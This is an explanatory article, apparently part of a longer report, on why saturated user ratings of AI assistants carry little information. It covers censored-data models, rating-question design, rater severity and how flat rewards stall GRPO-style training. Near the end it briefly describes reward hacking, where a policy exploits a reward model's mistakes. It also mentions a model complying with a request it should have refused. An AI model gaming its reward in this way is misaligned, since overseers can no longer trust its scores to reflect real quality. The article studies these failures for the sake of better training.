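The Tobit model, which economists developed for data with a limit, treats a top score as meaning "at least this much". It treats scores below the maximum as exact measurements, and for a score at the maximum it uses the probability that the true value lies above it. Statisticians call such data censored. *Robustness of statistical methods* distinguishes censoring from truncation, in which values beyond the limit are missing altogether. A Tobit model can account for censored five-star ratings, but it does not correct for users who left without rating, because they are absent from the data.

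Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated before-and-after tests to measure the error from ignoring a ceiling. With 100 people, 30% of first scores at the maximum and a real improvement of medium size, the ordinary test underestimated the improvement by 39%. If the second scores were also 50% more spread out than the first, it underestimated the improvement by 72%. With the same difference in spread but no true change, the ordinary test still reported a change 46% of the time with 100 people and 99% of the time with 500. False positives rose with sample size because the ceiling created a false difference between the scores, and larger samples make any difference easier to detect. A/B tests with millions of users could have the same problem. The Tobit versions kept false positives close to the intended 5%, though Wang and Li had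 drawn the true scores from a bell curve, as the model assumes.

The two methods can also give different answers on real data. Wang and Li reanalysed a memory test on which 33% of participants got full marks the first time and 42% the second. The ordinary estimate of the improvement was 0.18 words and not statistically significant, while the Tobit estimate was 0.38 words and significant. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of mood ratings after class were at the top of a seven-point scale. The estimated effect of mood before class was 0.28 in the ordinary model and 0.63 in the Tobit model.

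In these examples, between a quarter and a half of the scores are at the maximum, but on the freelance site described earlier, 85% of contracts had exactly five stars. A Tobit model would have to infer the shape of the whole curve from the remaining 15%. It also treats the steps between lower stars as equal, which the ordered probit does not. The ordered probit is therefore the better choice for star ratings, though estimates far above the top cutpoint depend mostly on the assumed curve.

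Ordinal models have another advantage that doesn't depend on guessing what lies above five stars: they can allow for generous and strict raters. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model for scores given to AI outputs. It sets the log-odds of receiving *k* stars rather than *k* − 1 to

θ − δ − α − τ_*k*

where θ is the quality of the assistant, δ the difficulty of the request, α the severity of the rater and τ_*k* the height of that particular step. A version that happens to attract lenient raters then gets no credit for it. To estimate α, though, the company needs several ratings from the same person, ideally of more than one version, and most users of assistants rarely rate anything.

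### Checks for saturation

The simplest check is the share of ratings in the top category. For thumbs, this is the positive rate. For stars, it has to be reported separately, because an average of 4.5 could come from an even mix of fours and fives or from a large majority of fives and a few ones. *SimGuide* (2026), which tests AI agents that plan according to a user's preferences, recommends publishing the share of perfect scores next to the mean. Its benchmark could detect all five differences between methods when the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, three when it ran on GPT-4o, and two when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models.

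Ratings have no fixed saturation level at which they become useless, and scores well below the ceiling can also fail to separate products. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), assessors judged language models on a counselling task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were each rated "Good" 73% of the time. Two other models tied at 54%, though their average positions clearly differed when assessors ranked the answers. The authors keep ranking as a tie-breaker, only for when ratings bunch together. Rewording the rating question is another remedy.

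A more direct check is to compare versions already known to differ. A company could give a small random group of users an older model and see whether their ratings are lower. If a model that is worse by every other measure gets the same score, the ratings are not sensitive enough to judge the next release. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to capability benchmarks. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, then converts the result into an index from 0 to 1. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

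The index needs some changes before anyone applies it to ratings. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that 10,000 questions count as 100, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full number, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category of saturation. For user ratings, the number of separate users is a better basis for the standard error. The paper also distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are indistinguishable although their scores are far below the ceiling. The tie at 73% may be stagnation, or the two models may have been about equally good at that task.

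A company can report results in log-odds as well as in percentage points. Suppose two versions each receive 20,000 ratings, and their positive rates are 97.0% and 97.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to +0.5 points, or from −0.05 to +0.19 in log-odds. A shift of 0.19 in log-odds would add almost 5 points to a product whose positive rate was 50%. The test was therefore too small to tell whether the versions are practically the same, although the narrow interval in points suggests that they are.

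The log-odds also help interpret a trend. If successive releases gain fewer and fewer points but the gains in log-odds hold steady, compression explains the slowdown. If the log-odds gains shrink too, either the improvements are getting smaller or users have stopped registering them, and the comparison with an older model can help tell which. In small samples, there may be no thumbs-down ratings at all, which makes the log-odds infinite. Chen and colleagues avoided this by adding half a rating to each count, and simulations with their sample sizes showed that the correction caused little bias.

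## Rating questions that separate good answers from better ones

A company that wants to know whether its good answers have become excellent has to change how it asks for ratings. The best evidence that this works comes from the freelance site described earlier, the one where average ratings rose to 4.85 stars.

### Stricter labels

In the summer of 2018, a freelancing site added an optional question to the private feedback form that clients fill in after each job. It randomly assigned clients to one of six versions of the question or to a control group without the question, and more than 66,000 clients gave feedback over 90 days. Garg and Johari (2019) analysed the results in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*. The verbal scales had two negative answers, one neutral and three positive, so that clients could praise most freelancers and still single out the best.

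| Question | Top answer | Mean, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, in numbers | 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating, in adjectives | "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Compared with expectations | "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |
| Compared with others hired | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| Same, with a note that the answer won't affect the freelancer's score | Same | 3.78 |
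| Same, with the answers in random order | Same | 3.46 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were five out of five. On the verbal scales, at most 35.8% of ratings were the top answer. The first two versions asked the same question, so the difference between their results came from the labels alone. Over 80% of freelancers still got "Above Average" or better, so clients had not become harsh.

The note about the freelancer's score made no detectable difference, perhaps because the form was already private. Garg and Johari suggest that people dislike feeling dishonest. Five stars has come to mean "fine", so a client can give mediocre work five stars without lying, but can't honestly call it the best work ever. This reluctance doesn't depend on rating a person, so it could apply to AI assistants too. No AI company appears to have published such a trial.

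The effect lasted for the 90 days of the test, and ratings did not visibly rise in any group. By comparison, when the site introduced a numeric scale in 2007, the average rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the first three months. Scores did rise among clients who gave at least ten ratings, by roughly one point per 100 ratings. People who hire freelancers take a long time to give that many ratings, but a frequent user of an assistant could do so much sooner.

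The new ratings also better predicted whether a client would hire the same freelancer again. The rehire rate was 1.56 times the average after "Best Freelancer I've Hired" and 1.18 times the average after a numeric five. Part of this gap comes from how common fives are. If 80.6% of freelancers get a five, the rehire rate after a five can't exceed 1/0.806, or 1.24 times the average, even if clients never rehire anyone else. Clients almost never rehired freelancers they had rated below five, so the numeric scale was already good at identifying the freelancers they would avoid. The verbal scale added distinctions among the rest.

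As a second test, Garg and Johari estimated each freelancer's quality from at least three ratings by clients in the other groups. Medium and high-quality freelancers got similar ratings on the numeric scale, but the gap was wider when clients compared them with others they had hired. This evidence is weaker because an estimate from as few as three ratings is noisy, and because most of the ratings came from verbal scales, which may have biased the test towards those scales.

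Another way to discourage automatic praise is to make it take longer. In February 2021 the music app Piki began unlocking its "dislike" button after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. Shahout and colleagues found that listeners became pickier and more alike, and that the weight of other listeners' opinions in predicting a rating rose from about 0.06 to 0.11. In a later randomised trial, a longer wait for "like" reduced likes but increased super-likes, apparently because people who had already waited nine seconds didn't mind three more. However, Piki's listeners had to rate every song, while users of an assistant can skip the rating, and most already do.

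### Why a question informs

The curve β(θ) introduced earlier, the chance that an item of quality θ gets a "yes", also determines how much a question can reveal. Where the curve is flat, better items get no more yeses than worse ones, and the ratings contain no information about the difference. Where it is steep, a few ratings are enough. To tell apart two items whose qualities differ by a small amount *d*, the number of ratings needed is proportional to

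β(1 − β) / (β′ · *d*)²

where β′ is the slope of the curve. The numerator is the noise discussed earlier, which shrinks near the ends of the scale, but a flat slope usually costs more than the lower noise saves.

Suppose an adequate version of an assistant gets a thumbs-up 96% of the time and an excellent one 98%. A company would need about 1,140 ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it instead asked users whether the answer was better than most they get, and the two versions got a "yes" 30% and 60% of the time, it would need only about 40 ratings per version. These percentages are invented, but the trial on the freelance site suggests that the wording of a question can change them a lot.

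The stricter question may get a "no" for both an adequate answer and a terrible one, which makes them hard to tell apart. In *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) therefore argue that the best curve depends on what the platform wants to learn. If it wants to find its worst sellers, everyone in the top half should get a "yes" at least 80% of the time, which leaves most of the range for separating the bottom half. Nearly every decent answer gets a "yes" from an ordinary thumbs-up button, so the button is better for finding bad answers than for choosing between two good models.

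In a simple case where the best of three items gets a "yes" 50% of the time and the worst 10%, the best curve gives the middle item a "yes" about 28% of the time, below the midpoint of 30%. Ratings are less noisy near 10%, so a slightly smaller gap is enough there.

A company can approximate the curve it wants by measuring the curves of real questions and mixing those questions. Shan and colleagues recount how Garg and Johari tried this with 200 online workers and ten short paragraphs that experts had graded. The workers judged whether each paragraph was a given adjective "or better", with adjectives from "Abysmal" to "Phenomenal". The best mix for ranking all the paragraphs equally well used "Fair" for most people, and the best mix for ranking the top ones shifted towards "Good". The mix produced nearly the intended curve except for the worst paragraphs, which none of the available questions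 could separate. A developer could test questions the same way on expert-graded answers before changing the rating button.

### Asking different users different questions

Garg and Johari looked for the best single question. Shan and colleagues later proved that two can do better. Starting from any curve β, a platform asks half its users a more lenient question and the other half a stricter one:

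β⁺ = min(2β, 1)  and  β⁻ = max(2β − 1, 0)

An item that got a "yes" 30% of the time now gets one 60% of the time on the lenient question and never on the strict one. Two ratings, one on each question, still give an average total of 0.6 yeses, but the variance of that total falls from 0.42 to 0.24. Because the expected score stays the same and the noise falls, the ranking improves unless the original curve is flat everywhere or jumps straight from 0 to 1.

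Splitting a question in two helps little when almost all ratings are already positive. For example, if an item with a 95% positive rate gets 100% on one question and 90% on the other, the variance falls only from 0.095 to 0.090. A company whose thumbs ratings are saturated first needs a stricter question, which it can then split.

If each user can get a different question, the best questions have a sharp threshold, where everyone says "yes" to an item above it and "no" to an item below it. An item's quality is its rank, so an item with quality 0.7 is better than 70% of the others. Accuracy is the average score over all pairs of items, where a pair scores 1 if the order is correct, 0 if the items tie and −1 if the order is wrong.

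With *k* = 4 ratings per item, the best thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They divide the items into five equal groups, and an item's number of yeses reveals its group. An item at 0.7 gets three. Two items in different groups always come out in the right order, and two in the same group tie. The chance that two random items share a group is 1/5, so the accuracy is 0.8, or in general

1 − 1/(*k* + 1)

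The thresholds are evenly spaced because the chance of a tie is the sum of the groups' squared widths, which is smallest when the widths are equal. Thresholds at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would leave the whole bottom half in one group, and accuracy would drop to 0.68. That might still be a good choice for a platform that cares only about the best items, since even spacing is best when every pair matters equally.

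Accuracy rises further if each question depends on the earlier answers. The first user gets the threshold 0.5. For an item at 0.7 the answer is "yes", so the next user gets 0.75 and says "no". The third gets 0.625 and the fourth 0.6875, and both say "yes". The four answers place the item between 0.6875 and 0.75, one of 16 equal groups. The accuracy is 15/16, or about 0.94, and in general

1 − 1/2^*k*

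Fixed questions would need 15 ratings per item to match four adaptive ones.

The platform must then rank items by the whole sequence of answers, because the number of yeses no longer means much. An item at 0.45 gets no, yes, yes, yes. An item at 0.8 gets yes, yes, no, no, and would lose to it on a simple count. Shan and colleagues prove that with counting, even the best adaptive questions can't beat 1 − 1/(*k* + 1), since four ratings allow only five different counts. They also give a formula for ratings that arrive in batches, and an upper limit for a single question. With four ratings per item, these give:

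| Questions for the four users | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same for all | at most 0.73 |
| Four fixed thresholds | 0.80 |
| Two rounds of two | 0.89 |
| Each chosen after the last answer | 0.94 |

These figures depend on users never misjudging which side of a threshold an item is on. Real questions have smoother curves, and Shan and colleagues leave open how quickly the gains shrink as the curves flatten. The adaptive method looks fragile because if the first user wrongly says "no" to the item at 0.7, the remaining questions search only the bottom half and can never return the item to the top half. With fixed questions, one wrong answer changes the count by one.

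The model also assumes that several people rate the same item. That is true of a seller or a film, but usually only one person reads an assistant's answer. A company can treat a version of the assistant as the item, but then every user rates a different answer, and even an excellent version will sometimes fall below a lenient threshold. The company also typically has two versions with thousands of ratings each, rather than thousands of items with four ratings each. The exponential gain therefore doesn't carry over. The result for splitting one question into two is more useful, because it holds for smooth curves, and showing different users questions of different strictness is easy. In an A/B test, both versions must get the same mix of questions, or the wording could cause a difference in their ratings.

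### Side-by-side comparison

Comparisons avoid the ceiling because the user has to say which of two answers is better. If users prefer the new version 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference, however good both versions are. But comparisons measure only relative quality, so they can't replace a check on absolute quality.

Comparisons can also saturate, by ending in draws. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 160,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer or call a draw. Between 30% and 40% were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the models are equally good and move their scores closer together.

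The team found little support for that reading. Draws were about as common between models with similar scores as between models with different ones, and only slightly rarer when the gap was very large. The request mattered more. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, according to labels that GPT-4.1 gave to a sample of 3,000. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the scores, the scores predicted later outcomes, including draws, 1–3% better in relative terms. Dropping the same number of comparisons at random did not improve the predictions. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) likewise reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when many comparisons ended in draws.

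Leaving out draws hides how often users notice a difference, though it may be right for ranking models. A version with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 draws has won two-thirds of its decided comparisons, and so has one with 6 wins, 3 losses and 91 draws. A company deciding whether an upgrade is worth its cost also needs to know the number of draws. It could learn more from each comparison by showing users two answers mainly on difficult or open-ended requests, but the result would then apply only to those requests.

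### Lenient and strict raters

Stricter wording changes everyone's ratings, but some people remain more generous than others. Researchers can correct for this afterwards if they have enough ratings from each person. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on judging edited images, converts each annotator's scores into that annotator's own percentiles before training a reward model. If a lenient annotator gives five points to 80% of images, four to 15% and less to the rest, a four is a poor score, around the 12th percentile. A four is an excellent score from someone who gives four or more to only a tenth of images.

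The many-facet Rasch model introduced earlier does this more carefully because it estimates task difficulty and rater severity together. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) used a Rasch model on data from OpenAI to separate the quality of summaries from the severity of their raters.

AI models that stand in for human raters need the same correction. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had language models judge how hateful social media comments were and placed them on a scale calibrated by people. The models differed from people in severity, and across 33 of them, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). A company's scores could therefore shift just because it upgraded its AI rater. Agreement among raters does not show that they are using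 the answer options as intended. On a question about violence, nine models agreed well with each other, but their use of the five options did not follow the intended order from weak to strong.

Severity adjustment has narrower uses for user ratings. A randomised A/B test already gives each version a similar mix of lenient and strict users, so the adjustment mostly reduces noise. It matters more when a company compares this month's ratings with last year's, because the people who rate may have changed. It can't help with users who give everything a thumbs-up, since their ratings don't vary.

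Severity adjustment can also hide real problems. If the assistant serves some users badly and they give it low ratings, a model with few ratings from each of them may treat those ratings as a sign of strictness and adjust them upward. To tell strict users from badly served ones, the company needs different people to rate the same answers, which seldom happens in ordinary use.

A company could give more weight to strict raters instead of adjusting for generous ones. Stoikov and colleagues compared the most generous quarter of Yelp's users, whose average rating was above 4.33 stars, with the strictest quarter, below 3.38. For each of 3,146 heavily reviewed restaurants, they repeatedly drew 20 raters from one group and tried to predict the restaurant's overall score from their ratings. The strict raters were better at identifying the restaurants with 4.5 stars. Generous users gave five stars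 to nearly everything, while strict users spread their ratings almost evenly over the scale, so each strict rating was more informative. But strict users of an AI assistant may also have different needs, in which case favouring them would improve the product for an unusual group.

### What users write next

Better rating questions only help if users answer them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and earlier evidence that asking for ratings frequently can make users less satisfied. But many users react in their next message by correcting a mistake or repeating the request. For example, a user who asks "Could you label the y-axis?" is pointing out a shortcoming in a chart they might well have given a thumbs-up.

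Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, as when users thanked a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Written feedback therefore reveals flaws better than it identifies excellent answers. It is also hard to collect automatically, since GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, even with an improved prompt.

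Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the complaint or only the original request, and trained two small models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints gave higher scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it gave lower scores in all four. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

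In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a stronger model and from 26% to 53% for a weaker one. Yet an AI judge comparing the two revisions usually chose the one written without feedback.

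The team then looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had solved the problem and the other had not. On real conversations, the judge picked the right revision in 34% of cases for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker. It seemed to favor changes in style over corrections of substance. Judges also did worse on problems that a model of similar ability couldn't fix unaided, which suggests that they often failed to detect the mistake.

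This fits one of the earlier results well. Liu and colleagues had used a reward model to compare the two kinds of rewritten answer. In only 19% of the LMSYS comparisons did it score the answer that used the complaint higher, or 48% when the complaint was included in its input. The same explanation fits the WildBench scores less clearly. GPT-4 graded WildBench and MT-Bench with the same instructions, so a general bias against feedback should have shown up on MT-Bench too. GPT-4 may have been less reliable on harder requests, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they couldn't test this.

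The researchers' measure of success favours revisions written with the user's feedback in view, because a second AI judge decided whether each revision had addressed that feedback. The judge agreed well with a human check on answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. The improvement is therefore well established for the inserted errors but less certain for real complaints.

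The inserted errors also allow a rough comparison between a thumbs-down and a written complaint. The weaker model fixed about 49% of them without feedback and 60% when told only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys. It fixed 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. Researchers could test whether training on such complaints makes a better assistant by repeating the experiment of Liu and colleagues on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass tests, where no judge has to recognise the improvement.

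## How saturated ratings weaken training

A company that compares two versions of an assistant can make up for saturated ratings by collecting more of them. In training, extra ratings help less, because the algorithm learns from differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model trained on saturated ratings scores every answer at about 0.97, the algorithm can learn almost nothing from the scores, even if some answers are much better than others.

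### Differences in reward

Many training algorithms estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that its average reward rises. For a prompt *x*, it is

E[(*R*(*y*) − *b*) · ∇ ln π(*y* | *x*)]

Here *y* is an answer sampled from the policy, π(*y* | *x*) is its probability given the prompt *x*, and *R*(*y*) is its reward. ∇ ln π(*y* | *x*) is the change in parameters that makes the answer more likely. The baseline *b* is often the average reward for the prompt, so answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, because the baseline rises by 10 too. When all the answers score alike, every *R*(*y*) − *b* is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

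Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient for a prompt can't exceed a limit proportional to the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its rewards. If the standard deviation becomes 1,000 times smaller, the limit becomes 100 times smaller. The limit doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model can learn as little from a prompt whose answers are all mediocre as from one whose answers are all excellent.

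The team then trained small language models on seven text tasks. In three of them, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning barely improved the reward on those prompts. To rule out the possibility that the models just rarely came across a good answer, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the prompts with little spread, while supervised training on correct answers quickly solved them.

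On a question-answering task, the default settings reached a reward of 0.10, and the obvious fixes (higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output) did no better. A higher learning rate enlarges the whole update, so prompts whose answers get similar rewards still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. A phase of supervised training beforehand raised the final reward to 0.54, and most of that benefit remained with only 1% of the labelled examples. But for saturated ratings, someone would first have to write answers better than the ones that already get a thumbs-up. The experiments also used no rewards learned from human feedback.

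Prompts whose rewards vary little can also harm training. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play games and solve maths problems, and sorted the prompts by reward variance. Rewards contributed more to the update when variance was higher. Regularisation, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, contributed the same amount for every prompt, so it made up most of the update where variance was low. The models drifted towards reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the prompt. An assistant trained on saturated ratings might drift towards generic answers in the same way, though the experiments did not involve user ratings.

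### Accuracy and spread

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. A model that scores a good answer 0.971 and a bad one 0.970 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that an accurate reward model can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives answers nearly equal scores.

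They tested this by treating an existing reward model's scores as the true human preferences. They compressed those scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. They also trained ordinary reward models, one of which had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. A policy trained with the perfectly accurate model improved more slowly than one trained with this model, even when measured by the true preferences. Across the reward models, true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

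The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With less accurate reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall, because the policy began to exploit their mistakes. A large spread in reward therefore speeds up training but doesn't ensure that training improves true quality.

If a company uses the predicted probability of a thumbs-up as the reward, saturated ratings reduce the spread of rewards, because probabilities are compressed near the ceiling. The difference in log-odds between 96% and 98% is about the same as between 50% and 67%, but the variance in reward is about 70 times as large for the second pair. Using the log-odds as the reward removes this compression.

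The effect of compression also depends on the training method. Choosing the best of several answers requires only a correct ranking, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, however close together its scores are. Rejection sampling, which one of the Meta teams used with predicted thumbs-ups, works this way, so compression should harm it less than it harms reinforcement learning.

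### Eight answers to one prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each, which takes the place of *R*(*y*) − *b*:

*A*_*i* = (*r*_*i* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and a rating predictor scores each 1 if it expects a thumbs-up and 0 if not. If four answers score 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the answers that scored 1 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If seven score 1, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so those seven get +0.38 each and the other gets −2.65. If all eight score 1, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing.

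If a prompt's positive rate is *p*, the chance that all eight agree is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. Bay and Yearick (2026) also show, in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, that with 0/1 rewards the size of the update is the group's standard deviation times a term for how the good answers differ from the bad ones. The last column below applies their formula with that term held constant.

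| Positive rate for the prompt | All eight agree | Average update, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 43% | 45% |
| 95% | 66% | 25% |
| 99% | 92% | 6% |

For a product as a whole, these shares of wasted groups are minimums, because the positive rate varies between prompts. If half the prompts have a positive rate of 90% and half 100%, the average is 95%, but 72% of groups of eight have identical ratings, compared with 66% if every prompt had a rate of 95%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had each attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would produce no update, and 17% would still produce none with groups of 64.

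Larger groups help, but they take more compute. Getting 95% of the update that a very large group would give takes 11 answers for a prompt with a positive rate of 50% and 69 for one with a rate of 95%. More groups are also wasted as training goes on, because a policy that gets better at earning positive scores produces more groups in which every answer scores positive.

### Dividing by a small spread

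A company can avoid exact ties by using the predicted probability instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is very small when the scores are nearly equal. If seven answers score 0.970 and one scores 0.972, the advantages are −0.38 for the seven and +2.65 for the one, as large as if the seven had scored 0 and the one had scored 1. A difference of 0.002 is probably within the predictor's error, so the policy may be learning from noise.

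*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines this problem in a recommender trained on people's votes. When the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, matching an item that one person named can earn the same advantage as matching one that all 40 named. One model's training collapsed after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers also controlled the length of its output, so the paper treats this 40-fold amplification as a worst case. The researchers also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which prevents a nearly unanimous group from producing a full-sized update. This kept training stable, but dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave better results on a 2-billion-parameter model.

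The danger is much smaller with 0/1 rewards. In a group of eight whose rewards aren't all the same, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. In training runs on problems with checkable answers, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the division gave hard prompts only about 17% more weight than easy ones. A bigger difference was that hard prompts produced an update on 2.1 steps per run, while easy ones produced one on 5.3.

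Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation of the scores. As Lambert notes, the division gives more weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division. In a simplified simulation by Bay and Yearick, however, GRPO, which keeps the division, raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Extra weight on rare outcomes is useful when a reliable checker identifies them, but riskier when the scores come from a rating predictor, because many of the differences near the ceiling may be errors.

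### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to discard groups in which all answers score the same and sample new prompts until the batch is full. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. When they added it as the last of several changes to GRPO, their model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 42 to 50. The model wrote more answers per step but needed fewer steps, so total training time changed little.

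The number of answers needed rises steeply as the positive rate approaches 100%. At 95%, the policy must write three groups of eight answers, on average, to get one usable group. At 99%, it must write 13 groups, or about 100 answers.

Discarding groups also changes what the policy learns. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it confines training to prompts of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more answers to hard prompts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on hard prompts, discarding strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards the rare correct ones. This is because a correct answer to a hard prompt almost always shares its group with wrong ones, so the group would have been kept anyway. Near a ceiling the effect should reverse, strengthening the push towards ordinary good answers more than the push away from rare bad ones. In another comparison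 with groups of eight, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back further progress once accuracy had peaked.

A more selective method ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and trains on the top ones, as one of the Meta teams does. Wang and colleagues kept the highest-variance prompts that together accounted for 90% of the total variance. Average success on four tasks rose by 6.9 points with PPO (an older algorithm), 3.7 with GRPO and 2.9 with DAPO, which already discards ties. In one set of tests, each training step took 26–41% less time because fewer prompts entered the update.

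High variance can come from noise rather than from differences in the quality of the answers. In a game where the player slips at random on ice, this method's advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the moves were random. Individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are noisy too, since the same answer can please one user and annoy another. A company that used them directly as rewards might select the prompts on which users disagree most, rather than those on which the assistant has most to learn.

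Companies can also rescale the reward. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic, a model that suggests improvements to another model's work, and rewards it for raising the score from *s*₀ to *s*₁ by approximately

ln((1 − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₁))

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 then earns 0.69, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06. For user ratings, this would reward the assistant for the fraction of thumbs-down ratings it eliminates. But it would also magnify the predictor's errors along with real differences. If the predictor wrongly scores an answer 0.99 instead of 0.98, that mistake also adds 0.69 to the reward.

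Another remedy is to add random noise to the rewards. *ReDit* (2025) reports that this speeds up training with 0/1 rewards. The noise carries no information about which answer is better, and in the plain policy gradient its effect averages out to zero. If it helps, the benefit must come from something else, such as how the noise interacts with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

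Finally, a developer can add bad answers on purpose. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each model only on maths problems it had solved eight times out of eight. Plain GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a small model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a larger one. Training still helped, probably because a model can solve a problem eight times in a row and still fail it later. When the model also wrote two deliberately wrong solutions for each group, the scores rose to 31.5 and 41.2.

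The added answers have to contain real mistakes. When Yang and colleagues merely added two zeros to each group's rewards, so that every correct answer got a positive advantage, the larger model's score fell to 32.9, below where it had started. Adding a reward model's finer-grained score to the 0/1 reward outperformed plain GRPO on both models. That result favours the stricter rating questions described earlier, which collect finer distinctions from users. Deliberately bad answers would be harder to use with ratings than with maths problems, where a wrong solution is easy to verify, because an answer meant to be bad may still please users.

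### Rewards with a deliberate ceiling

Some designers flatten the reward on purpose, so that very high scores add little extra reward. A reward model is least reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on, and training a policy to keep raising its score eventually produces such answers, which is one form of reward hacking. Flattening the reward reduces the training pressure toward very high scores.

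*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes the reward ln σ(*r* − *r*_ref), where σ is the logistic function, *r* is the reward model's score and *r*_ref is the score of a reference answer. This function flattens out for good answers but keeps falling for bad ones, so adding several transformed rewards favors answers that are good in every respect. Suppose one answer scores 3 points above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for harmlessness, while another equals the reference on both. The raw differences add up to zero for each answer. After the transformation, the totals are −3.1 and −1.4, so the second answer ranks higher.

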